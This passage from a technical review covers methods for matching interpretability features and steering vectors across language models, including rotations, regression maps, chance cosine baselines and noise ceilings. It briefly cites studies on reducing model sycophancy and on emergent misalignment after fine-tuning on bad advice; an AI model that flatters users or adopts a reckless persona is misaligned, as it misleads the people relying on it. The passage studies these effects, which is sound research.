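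Optimal transport avoids the threshold by letting a feature match several others in part. Each feature in A starts with a share of a fixed total weight, and each feature in B has to receive a share. The method minimizes the total dissimilarity between matched features, weighted by how much weight moves between them. Suppose A has two features with weight 1/2 each and B has four with weight 1/4 each. A feature in A can then send half its weight to each of two features in B, as it should if it has split into those two. However, if both dictionaries have the same size and all weights are equal, one of the optimal plans is always a one-to-one pairing, so researchers who want partial matches have to add a term that rewards spreading the weight. The basic method also makes every feature in A send all its weight, even if it has no real counterpart in B.

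### Fitting a rotation to shared inputs

The usual way to align two models' activation spaces is to run both models on the same texts, record pairs of activations (anchor pairs), and fit a map from one model's activations to the other's. The same map then converts features from the first model's space to the second's.

Researchers could also fit the map to the features themselves, but they would have to know which features correspond, and pairing them by cosine already requires the map. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map between the decoder vectors of two SAEs, one from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and one from a 9-billion-parameter one, and concluded that the two sets are approximately linearly related. Their fit assumes that features in the same position in the two SAEs correspond, although the order is normally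 arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection these two came from had started from the same random seed. The order may therefore be less arbitrary than usual, but some of the similarity might also be left over from the shared starting point.

With anchor pairs, orthogonal Procrustes has an exact solution. Let h_A and h_B be the two activations in an anchor pair, after subtracting each model's mean activation. The aim is to find the rotation or reflection Q that minimises the total squared distance

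Σ ‖h_B − Q h_A‖² = Σ ‖h_B‖² + Σ ‖h_A‖² − 2 Σ h_Bᵀ Q h_A

The first two sums on the right don't depend on Q, because a rotation leaves the length of h_A unchanged. It remains to make the last sum as large as possible. Let

C = Σ h_B h_Aᵀ

This matrix records how strongly each coordinate of B varies with each coordinate of A. The sum to be maximised equals the trace of QᵀC, the total of its diagonal entries.

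The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a rotation or reflection, followed by a stretch along the axes, followed by another rotation or reflection:

C = U S Vᵀ

S is diagonal, and its entries s₁, s₂, … are zero or positive. Substituting this into the trace and moving the factors around gives

trace(QᵀC) = trace(S Z) = s₁z₁₁ + s₂z₂₂ + …, where Z = VᵀQᵀU

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum therefore can't exceed s₁ + s₂ + …, and it reaches this limit when Z is the identity matrix. Solving VᵀQᵀU = I for Q gives

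Q = U Vᵀ

The quarter-turn from the toy models A and B can serve as a test. It doesn't change the third coordinate, so we can ignore that coordinate here. Suppose that model A has the activations (2, 0) and (0, 1) on two texts, and that model B has (0, 2) and (−1, 0). (We don't subtract the means, to keep the numbers simple.) The matrix C has the rows (0, −1) and (4, 0), and its singular values are 4 and 1. Replacing both with 1 gives the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). This matrix sends every (x, y) to (−y, x), which is the expected quarter-turn.

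### What a rotation assumes

Q preserves all lengths and angles, which limits how far it can bend A's space to fit B's but also prevents it from correcting differences in scale. If B represents everything that A does but has three times the spread along one axis, no rotation will line the two up exactly.

Q also doesn't adjust for differences in scale between models. Sadeghi and Becker report that activations at the layer they studied have a typical length of about 10 in their Llama model, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. When Q maps a direction from Llama to Gemma, the direction keeps its Llama length. Sadeghi and Becker use Q only for probes and cosines, where length makes no difference.

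The number of anchor pairs matters because Q treats every singular value alike. Large singular values belong to patterns that the two models clearly share. Small ones may be mostly noise, but they influence Q just as much. With 200 anchor pairs and a width of 4,096, all but 199 of the singular values are exactly zero, and the data say nothing about how Q should turn the remaining 3,897 dimensions. (Factor analysts discovered long ago that a fitted rotation can also produce impressive agreement from noise, which is one reason to test the map on held-out data.)

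*CHORUS* (2026), a study of decoding images from brain recordings, shows a trade-off between the number and the quality of anchor pairs. Its method estimates which recordings from different people correspond, then uses those pairs to fit a map between the people. The Hungarian algorithm gives 200 pairs, of which about 73% (roughly 147) are correct. Mutual nearest neighbours give about 134 pairs, of which 78% (roughly 105) are correct. In a further test that fitted maps to fixed sets of pairs, restricting the Hungarian pairs to the smaller set made the map worse, even though a larger share of the pairs was correct. The map got worse both because there were fewer pairs and because of which pairs remained. Brain recordings are far noisier than model activations, but the same trade-off would apply to any map fitted to estimated pairs.

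When models split text into different tokens, their activations may not correspond one to one. Sadeghi and Becker take the activation at the last token of each text. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, take the maximum of each coordinate over the sequence. They map language models to the labelled features of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, using 500,000 sequences to fit the map and another 500,000 to test it. They also scale each resulting vector to length one, so Procrustes maximises cosines, since ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v) for vectors of length one. Of the five methods they tried, including linear regression, Procrustes retrieved the right features best.

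Taking maxima makes sense for SAE coefficients because each one has its own meaning. In a residual stream, it can hide the relationship that Procrustes is used to find. Suppose a text has two tokens, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one model. In a second model, the activations are rotated by a quarter-turn, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The maxima are (1, 1) in the first model and (0, 1) in the second. These vectors have different lengths, so no rotation maps one to the other, even though the original activations differ by an exact rotation.

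### Regression and unequal widths

Linear regression drops the requirement that the map be a rotation. Sadeghi and Becker predict B's activation as M h_A + b, where M can be any matrix of the right shape and b is a constant vector. (A linear map with such a constant is an affine map.) They choose M and b to minimise

Σ ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖² + α‖M‖²

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The second term, the ridge penalty, discourages large entries, and α sets its strength. If the activations have had their means subtracted, b disappears and the solution is

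M = C (Σ h_A h_Aᵀ + αI)⁻¹

with the same C as before. Procrustes discards the singular values of C, whereas regression uses C whole and divides out how much A's activations vary in each direction.

M preserves sums and multiples of vectors, but it can stretch, shrink and shear the space, so lengths and angles can change. Because M is fitted by regression, it maps a pattern's direction in A to a vector close to zero if the pattern has hardly any linear relationship with B's activations. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it doesn't show this shrinkage, but reporting how much shorter the vector became would.

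A general map has far more freedom than a rotation, so it needs more anchor pairs. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps to 12,800 neutral texts, a few for each of the several thousand coordinates, and chose α on another 3,200. The maps predicted 48% to 70% of the variance in the target's activations on held-out neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts used to test truthfulness and sentiment. Overall accuracy can therefore greatly overstate how well a map works for the concept under study.

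If B is wider than A, neither method can fill B's space, because a linear map from 2,048 dimensions into 4,096 has an image of at most 2,048 dimensions. Procrustes still works, although C is no longer square and Q = U Vᵀ uses only as many columns of U and V as the smaller width. Q still preserves all lengths and angles when it maps from the narrow model to the wide one. In the other direction it discards some dimensions, so vectors that differ only in those become identical. Bello and colleagues caution that there may be several valid maps from a narrower model to a wider one. Their hypothesis that an affine map exists is meant for models with the same tokenizer and training data.

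Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit affine maps between two models' activations in both directions at once. Maps fitted separately don't undo each other, so they add a penalty for the error that remains after mapping an activation to the other model and back. They connect each layer of the first model to the layer of the second whose activations correlate most strongly with its own after linear adjustments.

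A map between two models can have a small round-trip error and still work poorly. Chen and colleagues mapped activations from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B and let the larger model finish the computation. Its next-token loss was 39% higher than normal. When they instead mapped the activations back to the 2B model, that model's loss rose by less than 1%. The larger space has enough room to hold the smaller model's activations without losing information, even if the map puts them where the larger model can't make full use of them.

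### Different rules for steering vectors and probes

With a general linear map, steering vectors and probes need different treatment. A steering vector is a shift. If δ moves model A from h_A to h_A + δ, the corresponding point in B moves by

M(h_A + δ) + b − (M h_A + b) = M δ

The constant cancels, so the forward map M carries a steering vector from A to B.

A probe w turns an activation of A into a score, wᵀh_A. To get the same score from an activation of B, the first step is to translate that activation back into A's coordinates. Let N and c be the matrix and constant of the reverse map, so that h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Then

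wᵀh_A ≈ wᵀ(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)ᵀh_B + wᵀc

The probe in model B is therefore Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w. The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect which texts score higher.

These rules explain why stretching an axis by 3, as in the earlier example, has opposite effects on steering vectors and probes. M multiplies a steering vector's coordinate on that axis by 3, and Nᵀ divides a probe's coordinate by 3. For a rotation Q, the reverse map is Qᵀ, whose transpose is Q, so both rules give the same result. Sadeghi and Becker use this as a control, and it also works for their unequal widths, as long as Qᵀ is the reverse map.

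Carrying a probe between models by the wrong rule can eliminate most of its above-chance performance, but the loss isn't always obvious. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much of the target probe's above-chance performance a probe from another model retained. Under the correct rule, the share was 81% to 91% across all twelve combinations of concept and model pair. Under the steering rule, it fell to between −10% and 17% in the four combinations with Gemma as the target. In the other eight it was 62% to 87%, which might seem respectable to a researcher who had never tried the correct rule. The Procrustes map did about as well as the correct regression rule in ten of the twelve combinations and clearly worse in the two that carried sentiment probes into Gemma. Steering vectors carried by the probe rule lost some of their effect in every combination.

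An SAE feature needs both rules, because its encoder vector works like a probe and its decoder vector like a steering vector. Chen and colleagues transfer whole SAEs this way. They map the second model's activations into the first model's space, run them through the original SAE, and map the output back. Because both maps are affine, the result is itself an SAE on the second model, with encoder vectors Nᵀe, decoder vectors M d, and adjusted constants. When the second model is wider, all the new vectors lie in a subspace whose dimension is at most the first model's width. Chen and colleagues give this as part of the reason the transferred SAEs reconstruct activations less well than SAEs trained on that model from scratch.

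A study that requires both encoder and decoder cosines to exceed 0.7 across models would have to map the encoder and decoder vectors separately. To compare the features' coefficients as well, it would first have to rescale M d to length one and adjust the coefficients to match.

### Comparing profiles over shared inputs

Researchers can avoid fitting a map between models by comparing the features' coefficients on the same inputs. A feature's coefficients on 10,000 texts form a list of 10,000 numbers, called its profile, so profiles have the same length even when the models differ in width. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* compares profiles over posts by cosine, and *Semantic Convergence* compares profiles by Pearson correlation. The same pairing rules then apply, with profile similarities in place of decoder cosines. Rotating a model's coordinates leaves the profiles unchanged if the encoder vectors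 rotate with the activations.

A slightly different kind of profile works for points and directions without an encoder. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes relative representations, which replace an activation's coordinates with its angles to the activations on a set of shared examples. In toy model A, the activation on the sample review was (3, 1, 2), and its cosine with the sentiment direction, (1, 0, 0), is 3/√14, or 0.80. In toy model B, the activation was (−1, 3, 2), and its cosine with the sentiment direction, (0, 1, 0), is also 0.80. The two sentiment directions have a raw cosine of 0, but they would have identical profiles over any set of examples.

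Relative representations still rely on angles, so they assume that the models differ by no more than a rotation and a change of scale. Stretching an axis changes the angles and therefore the profile. A probe's raw scores don't have this problem, because the probe changes along with the activations. A steering vector's dot product with an activation does, so a profile of the vector's effects on the output would be more appropriate. For SAE features, Chen and colleagues build a profile that combines activity and effect. On each token, they multiply the feature's coefficient by its decoder vector's direct contribution to the next token's score, and they correlate the products across models. This requires both models to use the same tokens.

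Pairing features by activity profile can give different pairs than pairing them by decoder vector, even within a single model. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) paired features of an image model by decoder cosine and then again by their average activity on each of 50,000 images. On each of three consistency measures, the ranking of several dictionary-learning methods was the same under both pairings. This supports using decoder cosine, which takes less compute, to rank methods, but it doesn't show that the individual pairs agree.

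A profile reflects only the inputs used to compute it. A feature for legal citations will have a profile of zeros on a collection of recipes, and two features that are always active together in the sample may activate separately on other inputs. Averaging over a whole text or image avoids the problem of different tokens but hides where each feature was active, so a feature for opening brackets and one for closing brackets would look almost the same.

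Linear maps and Pearson correlations can also miss nonlinear relationships. Suppose one model has a coordinate x that ranges evenly from −1 to 1, and the other model stores x² instead. x determines x² exactly, but their correlation is zero because x² is the same for x and −x. Under linear regression, the first coordinate would appear to have no counterpart. Paulo and Belrose mention evidence that some features of language models can't be reduced to single directions, and they suggest that SAEs trained from different seeds might learn different linear approximations of the same nonlinear feature. Every pair of vectors could then fall below the threshold even though both SAEs describe the same feature.

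## How similar unrelated directions look by chance

A cosine of 0.3 between two directions can be strong evidence of a connection or no evidence at all. It depends on which cosines the same procedure gives for directions that have nothing to do with each other. The spread of those values is the null distribution. It is easiest to work out for directions that already share coordinates, such as the decoder vectors of two SAEs trained on the same layer. (Fitting a rotation first raises chance agreement, and the profiles of rarely active features have chance correlations of their own.)

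### Two random directions

If a cosine above 0.7 counted as a match, about a quarter of random pairs of directions in two dimensions would match. The angle between two random directions is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 180 degrees, and a cosine above 0.7 means an angle below about 46 degrees. In three dimensions, 15% of random pairs would match.

The cosines shrink as the number of dimensions grows, and *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) derives the rate from symmetry. A version of the argument goes as follows. Let u and v be independent random vectors of length one in d dimensions, and choose the coordinates so that v lies along the first axis. The cosine is then simply u₁, the first coordinate of u. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. Each coordinate is also as likely to be negative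 as positive. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

1/√d

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for a model of width 4,096 and 0.036 for Pythia-160M, whose width is 768. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact density of the cosine z, which is proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2). In 768 dimensions this density is very close to a normal distribution, and over 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.108 and 0.108. A cosine of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations above zero, and the probability that a random pair reaches it, calculated from the exact density, is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

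### The best of many candidates

SAE studies compare each feature with a whole dictionary and keep the best match, which raises the cosines expected by chance. The chance that one random candidate exceeds a cosine of c is at most about exp(−dc²/2). With F candidates, the expected number above c is at most F times as large, and this limit equals 1 when

c = √(2 ln F / d)

For 16,384 candidates in 768 dimensions, c is 0.16. The expression gives a slight overestimate. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, use a similar expression for the largest coordinate of a random vector and caution that it gives only the approximate scale. The normal distribution gives a better estimate of about 0.14, because one value in 16,384 lies more than 3.84 standard deviations above the mean and the standard deviation here is 0.036. For 131,072 candidates in 4,096 dimensions, the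 same calculation gives about 0.07.

Two unrelated dictionaries of 16,384 features each would have a mean maximum cosine similarity of about 0.14 in 768 dimensions. Pairing the features one-to-one could lower this value but not raise it. The most similar of all 268 million pairs would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.21.

The size of the dictionary matters little because the value depends on its logarithm. Having eight times as many candidates raises the value from 0.14 to 0.16, and taking absolute values, which doubles the number of candidates, adds less than 0.01. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) proves a general result of this kind. As *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) explains it, even the two closest random vectors are nearly perpendicular as long as the logarithm of the number of vectors is small compared with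 the number of dimensions.

A threshold of 0.7 is so far above these values that almost any pair of features that meets it is too similar to be two random directions. That is weak evidence that two features match, because nobody expects two SAEs trained on the same activations to produce unrelated random vectors. Even the mismatched pair of features from Paulo and Belrose has a similarity of 0.44, which is also too high for random directions.

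### When activations concentrate in a few directions

The random-direction calculation treats every direction as equally likely, but activations don't point in all directions equally often. One reason is that their mean may lie far from the origin. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, because they share a large first coordinate. After subtracting their mean, (10, 0), their cosine is −1.

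*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) uses this effect to criticise a common measure of anisotropy, the average cosine between random activations. The average approaches 1 when the mean activation is far from the origin and is 0 when the mean is zero, however the activations are spread. So an average of 0 after centring doesn't show that unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, because large positive and negative cosines may cancel.

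The second departure, an uneven spread, remains after centring. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the vectors along their principal directions. The participation ratio turns them into an effective number of dimensions:

d_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that the effective dimension, d_eff, equals 1 if a single direction carries all the variance and d if all directions carry the same amount. The dot product of two independent draws has a mean square of λ₁² + λ₂² + …, and the squared length of each draw averages λ₁ + λ₂ + …. Dividing the square root of the first sum by the second gives a typical cosine of about 1/√d_eff if d_eff is much larger than 1. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), which uses this result in quantum computing, concludes that the effective dimension should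 replace the ordinary one whenever the variance is spread unevenly across directions.

The effective dimension can be tiny even in a wide model. Suppose one direction carries half of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. Then d_eff is 4, which is too small for 1/√d_eff to accurately approximate the root-mean-square cosine of unrelated vectors. The directly calculated value is about 0.34, more than 20 times the value when all directions have equal variance.

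The following values are calculated from the exact density, assuming that the vectors spread evenly over the given number of dimensions and not at all over the others.

| Effective dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Best of 16,384 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

At 20 effective dimensions, a single random pair exceeds 0.7 only about once in 5,000 tries. But a feature with no real counterpart would find at least one match among 16,384 candidates about 97% of the time. (The formula √(2 ln F / d) breaks down here. It gives 0.99.)

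Effective dimensions near 20 do occur, at least in small networks. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) measured 22.6 in an image encoder of width 64, partway through a training procedure intended to spread the outputs evenly. By the end of training, it had risen to about 40. Small samples lower the estimate. According to the same paper, 256 samples from a perfectly even distribution in 64 dimensions give about 51 instead of 64. Steering vectors are usually few, so their effective dimension is particularly hard to estimate.

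A model's SAE features may have a different effective dimension (d_eff) from its activations. Every decoder vector has length one, whether its feature is common or rare, so these vectors may be spread more evenly across directions than the activations are. A study could compute d_eff from the decoder vectors and report it beside the threshold.

### Null distributions that keep more structure

Random directions differ from a model's real directions in many ways, so two real directions can have a higher cosine similarity than random ones for reasons unrelated to a shared concept. A stricter null distribution keeps most of the real directions' structure and removes only the correspondence being tested.

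Basavaraj and Kumar measured a baseline for attention heads. They computed the cosine between a head's output at a token and the head's value vector for that token, which is the information the token contributes through that head. They then replaced the value vector with that of a random earlier token in the same text. Across nine models with 5,408 heads in total, this baseline was 48% to 63% of the original cosine. In Pythia-6.9B, the average cosine was 0.340 with the token's own value vector and 0.198 with a random earlier token's.

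For steering vectors, researchers can draw random directions from the few principal directions in which activations vary most. They can also keep the real pairs of positive and negative texts but randomly reverse the sign of each pair's difference before averaging. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared both methods with ordinary random directions. Its steering vector, built from 128 pairs of texts, was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with users who are wrong). The researchers scaled every vector to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount. At that strength, the real vector shifted the model's preference between the two answers by 4.23 in log-odds.

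| Source of 320 directions | Standard deviation of the cosine with the real vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of the effect | Larger effect than the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All directions | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 |
| Top eight activation directions | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 |
| Real pairs with random signs | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 |

At the 1% level, the real vector's average effect was significant against the first two sets but not against the third, where the corrected p-value was 0.016. The four directions that beat it had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were close to copies of it.

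By the earlier calculation, the cosine between a random direction in eight dimensions and any fixed vector in the same eight dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√8, or about 0.35. The measured 0.338 in the second row is close to this, which suggests that the steering vector lay almost entirely within the top eight activation directions.

Random signs preserve so much of the original vector because the pairs resemble each other. If all 128 differences lay along one line, every choice of signs would give a vector on that line, with a cosine of 1 or −1. More generally, Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

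A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the direction of the average difference and rms is the root mean square over all pairs. A is the typical share of a difference's length that lies along u. It was 0.606 here, close to the measured 0.577. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because the component along u and the total length of the randomised vector shrink at the same rate. In 21 combinations of data, model and layer, all from two related series of Qwen models, the standard deviation was between 0.44 and 0.92.

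Luo and colleagues stress that this overlap does not invalidate the test, which depends on whether the two texts in a pair are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. But it does limit what a failure means, because the test compares the vector with near-copies of itself. A researcher could test a match between two steering vectors by randomising the signs for one and computing its cosine with the other. If those cosines also had a standard deviation of 0.577, an observed cosine of 0.7 would be only 1.2 standard deviations above zero.

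The same experiment shows why outperforming random directions is weak evidence that a particular vector is special. On average, directions whose cosine with the real vector was near 0 had 29% of its effect, those at 0.30 had 73%, and those at 0.69 had 91%. The averages show no jump near 0.7, though they mix the three kinds of directions and cover one behaviour at one layer of one model.

Many steering studies compare their vectors only with random directions. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses eight random directions per model and counts an effect only if it lies more than 3.5 standard deviations from their average effect. A wide margin makes sense when the standard deviation is estimated from only eight values, but it doesn't solve the problem that all eight directions are almost perpendicular to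 the steering vector.

Researchers can also shuffle the texts' positive and negative labels and recompute the vector. The new vector reflects whatever varies most in the texts, so a null distribution built this way accounts for anisotropy without a separate estimate of d_eff. When there are several concepts or domains, researchers can shuffle those labels instead.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read the same responses as coming from a reckless speaker and from a cautious one, and extracted a four-dimensional subspace from the differences in each of four domains. The subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. But subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across the domains (0.801 versus 0.513), and a permutation test over domain labels did not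 show more sharing for the persona contrast. Nadaf considers the comparison with style unfair, because a formal tone looks much the same in every domain, and notes that the shared persona and style subspaces overlap little with each other (0.182). Either way, the factor of 657 doesn't show that the sharing is unusual for concepts of this kind.

The same work compares three versions of the model that were fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice. After Nadaf removed a common component, the directions in which fine-tuning had shifted their activations had a similarity of 0.90. That is far above both the floor of 0.014 that the formula 1/√d gives for random directions and the 0.11 reached by versions with matched random changes to the weights. The 0.11 is higher than the floor because removing a common component leaves related remainders even when nothing is shared, which the formula doesn't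 take into account.

Finally, researchers can run the whole procedure on an untrained model with random weights. Its activations still depend on which tokens it reads, so two SAEs trained on them might agree on features for common tokens. Any further agreement in the trained model would then be due to what it had learned. This control suits claims about learned concepts better than claims that an SAE is reproducible, since SAE features could be reproducible even on an untrained model.

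### How noise limits similarity

The cosine expected by chance is the lower reference point for judging a match. The upper reference point is often below 1, because researchers estimate steering vectors from a limited number of texts, so two estimates of the same direction can differ. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) splits its patients into two halves, computes the same direction from each, and uses the cosine between the two as the standard for comparing different directions.

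Suppose that the true difference between positive and negative activations is s, and that half of the texts give the estimate s + e, where e is noise. In a space with many effective dimensions, the noise is nearly perpendicular both to s and to the noise in the other half. The dot product of the two estimates is then about ‖s‖², and each has a squared length of about ‖s‖² + ‖e‖². Their cosine, called the split-half cosine, is

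r = ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖e‖²)

Using all the texts halves the average squared length of the noise, so two estimates based on that many texts would have a cosine of

R = ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖e‖²/2) = 2r / (1 + r)

R is the reliability of the full estimate. The last expression is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use for the correlation between two halves of a test.

Noise makes each estimate longer than the true vector by a factor of 1/√R without changing the average dot product between two independent estimates. If two true directions have a cosine of ρ, their estimates therefore have a cosine of about

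ρ √(R₁R₂)

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the same two formulas for correlations. Even if the true directions are identical (ρ = 1), the cosine will be only about √(R₁R₂).

Suppose that one steering vector has a split-half cosine of 0.91 and another has 0.45. Their reliabilities are 1.82/1.91 = 0.95 and 0.90/1.45 = 0.62, so the limit on their measured cosine is √(0.95 × 0.62), or about 0.77. To reach a threshold of 0.7, the true directions would need a cosine of at least 0.91. Directions with a true cosine of 0.9 would have a measured cosine of about 0.69 and be judged not to match.

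A single split can give an unusually high or low estimate by chance, so researchers usually average over many splits, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes. They should also apply the Spearman–Brown correction. Basavaraj and Kumar omit it, so they don't treat their own limit as a strict bound.

The amount of noise depends on how well the individual pairs agree. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures this agreement by the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the resulting steering vector. Averaging can make up for a lot of disagreement. By the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula, 100 pairs give a reliability of 0.92 if their differences have an average cosine of only 0.1 with each other, and 0.50 if the average cosine is 0.01.

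The derivation assumes that the errors in the two vectors are independent. Using the same texts for both can violate this assumption and make the vectors look more alike than they are. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computes vectors for 1,036 concepts from short stories. It avoids the problem by comparing a concept's vector from one half of the stories with its neighbour's vector from the other half. In all three models it studies, every concept was at least 2.4 times as far from its nearest neighbour as noise alone would explain. The median cosine between "warmth vs coldness" and the other 1,035 concepts was 0.163, which shows that different concepts are not perpendicular in practice.

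A high split-half cosine doesn't prove that a vector captures the intended concept. If all the texts follow one template, both halves contain the same quirks, and the resulting vectors will both reflect those quirks too.

### Steering vectors for text and images

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, combined a chance baseline with split-half checks and a test of whether cosine similarity predicts steering. They studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that each generate text and images with a single set of weights. For each of eight concepts, such as sad–happy or small–large, they made 100 pairs of sentences and 100 pairs of images that differed only in that concept, then computed one steering vector from the sentences and one from the images. Because both vectors came from the same model, they could be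 compared without a fitted map.

The standard deviation of the cosine between random directions, 1/√d, is 0.016 in UniAR, 0.014 in Emu3.5 and 0.018 in Liquid. Zeng and colleagues count a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds 2/√d. They compared the vectors in early, middle and late layers, leaving out left–right, which rarely steered. In UniAR and Liquid, 30 of the 42 remaining cosines were above the baseline, compared with about one expected if all the vectors were random.

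Passing this test requires very little similarity. The text and image vectors for emotion in the middle layers of Emu3.5 had a cosine of 0.09, which is six standard deviations above zero, even though the vectors were 85 degrees apart. The highest cosines were 0.60 in UniAR, 0.51 in Liquid and 0.24 in Emu3.5, so no model would have had a match at a threshold of 0.7.

The baseline assumes that directions are spread evenly, which is doubtful for these models. In UniAR's middle layers, the average cosine was 0.75 between two random text activations and 0.65 between a text activation and an image activation. After Zeng and colleagues scaled the activations to length one and subtracted the midpoint between the text and image means, these values fell to 0.17 and −0.17. Centring doesn't change the steering vectors, because each is the difference between two means and any constant cancels, but an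 uneven spread could still raise their cosines. Comparing text vectors with image vectors for different concepts would test this. But the cosines already measured for size, depth and left–right in UniAR's middle layers were all between −0.02 and 0.03, which would be unlikely if unrelated vectors often had large cosines.

Text and image activations for the same concept were far apart. In those layers, the average happy image was 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. But the vector from sad to happy in text was similar to the one in images, with a cosine of 0.47.

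Noise explains little of the low similarity elsewhere. Split-half cosines were at least 0.91, except for the image vectors for emotion and left–right in Emu3.5 and Liquid, where they ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. In the worst case for emotion in Emu3.5, noise limits the measurable cosine to 0.77, and correcting for this raises the cosine only from 0.09 to about 0.12.

To test whether cosine predicts steering, Zeng and colleagues added each vector to the other medium's tokens at a range of strengths. A language model judged whether the output had moved towards the intended concept. They then divided the score of the transferred vector by that of the vector made for the medium, and called the ratio recovery. Over all models, concepts and layer ranges, the rank correlation between cosine and average recovery was 0.38. The separate results varied widely:

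| Model | Transfer | Rank correlation with recovery | Rank correlation with the transferred vector's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | Text to images | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| UniAR | Images to text | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Emu3.5 | Text to images | −0.27 | 0.42 |
| Emu3.5 | Images to text | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Liquid | Text to images | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| Liquid | Images to text | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Zeng and colleagues point out that the correlation with recovery is clearest where the medium's own vector works well and the ratio is therefore more reliable. But only the result for text to images in UniAR is significant by both measures. Each correlation also rests on 21 points from only seven concepts in three layer ranges, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent points would provide.

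Two vectors for a single concept can have a cosine near zero and still have similar steering effects. In UniAR's middle layers, the text and image vectors for far–near had a cosine of 0.03, no more than about two standard deviations from zero. Yet the text vector recovered 85% of the image vector's effect on images, and the image vector recovered 96% of the text vector's effect on text.

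## What factor analysis found about congruence thresholds and fitted rotations

Decades before the first sparse autoencoders, psychologists were rotating factors into agreement and used cut-offs to judge whether they matched. They learned that a fitted rotation can make unrelated vectors look alike. The effect is moderate with a few factors, but with thousands of dimensions it can make pure noise match almost perfectly.

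### Factors and loadings

Factor analysis looks for factors that could produce the correlations between people's answers. It models a person's answer to item i, on a standardised scale, as

zᵢ = λᵢ₁F₁ + λᵢ₂F₂ + … + eᵢ

where F₁, F₂ and so on are the person's scores on the factors, the λs are the item's loadings and eᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that item. If the factors are uncorrelated, the model predicts the correlation between two items by multiplying their loadings factor by factor and adding up. Two items that load 0.8 and 0.7 on the first factor, and 0 on the second, should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Rotating the two factors by 45 degrees changes the first item's loadings to 0.57 and 0.57 and the second item's to 0.49 and 0.49. The predicted correlation is still 0.57 × 0.49 + 0.57 × 0.49 = 0.56. The correlations therefore fit both sets of factors equally well, just as a transformer's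 output is the same after a rotation of its residual stream. Researchers usually choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret, in which each item loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest.

When a second team gives the same items to other people, its factors may come out in a different order, with different signs and in a different rotation, and sampling error changes every loading a little. Researchers then have to decide whether the factors are the same. McCrae, Zonderman and colleagues (1996) faced this decision in *Evaluating Replicability of Factors in the Revised NEO Personality Inventory*, which tested the five-factor model of personality on a new sample of 229 adults. Confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a structure specified in advance, gave unimpressive measures of fit, even though the loadings approximated the standard five factors. The alternative was to rotate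 the new factors towards the standard ones and measure how well they agreed. In *A comparison of factor-matching techniques*, which summarises work from his 1977 dissertation, Ten Berge points out that researchers who fail to find matching factors often conclude that none exist, while those who succeed may have found a match that is due to chance.

### Where 0.85 and 0.95 came from

Lovik and colleagues trace the congruence coefficient to Cyril Burt, who introduced it in 1948 as an "unadjusted correlation coefficient", presumably because it is calculated without subtracting the means. It became popular and got its present name through Tucker's *A Method for Synthesis of Factor Analysis Studies* (1951).

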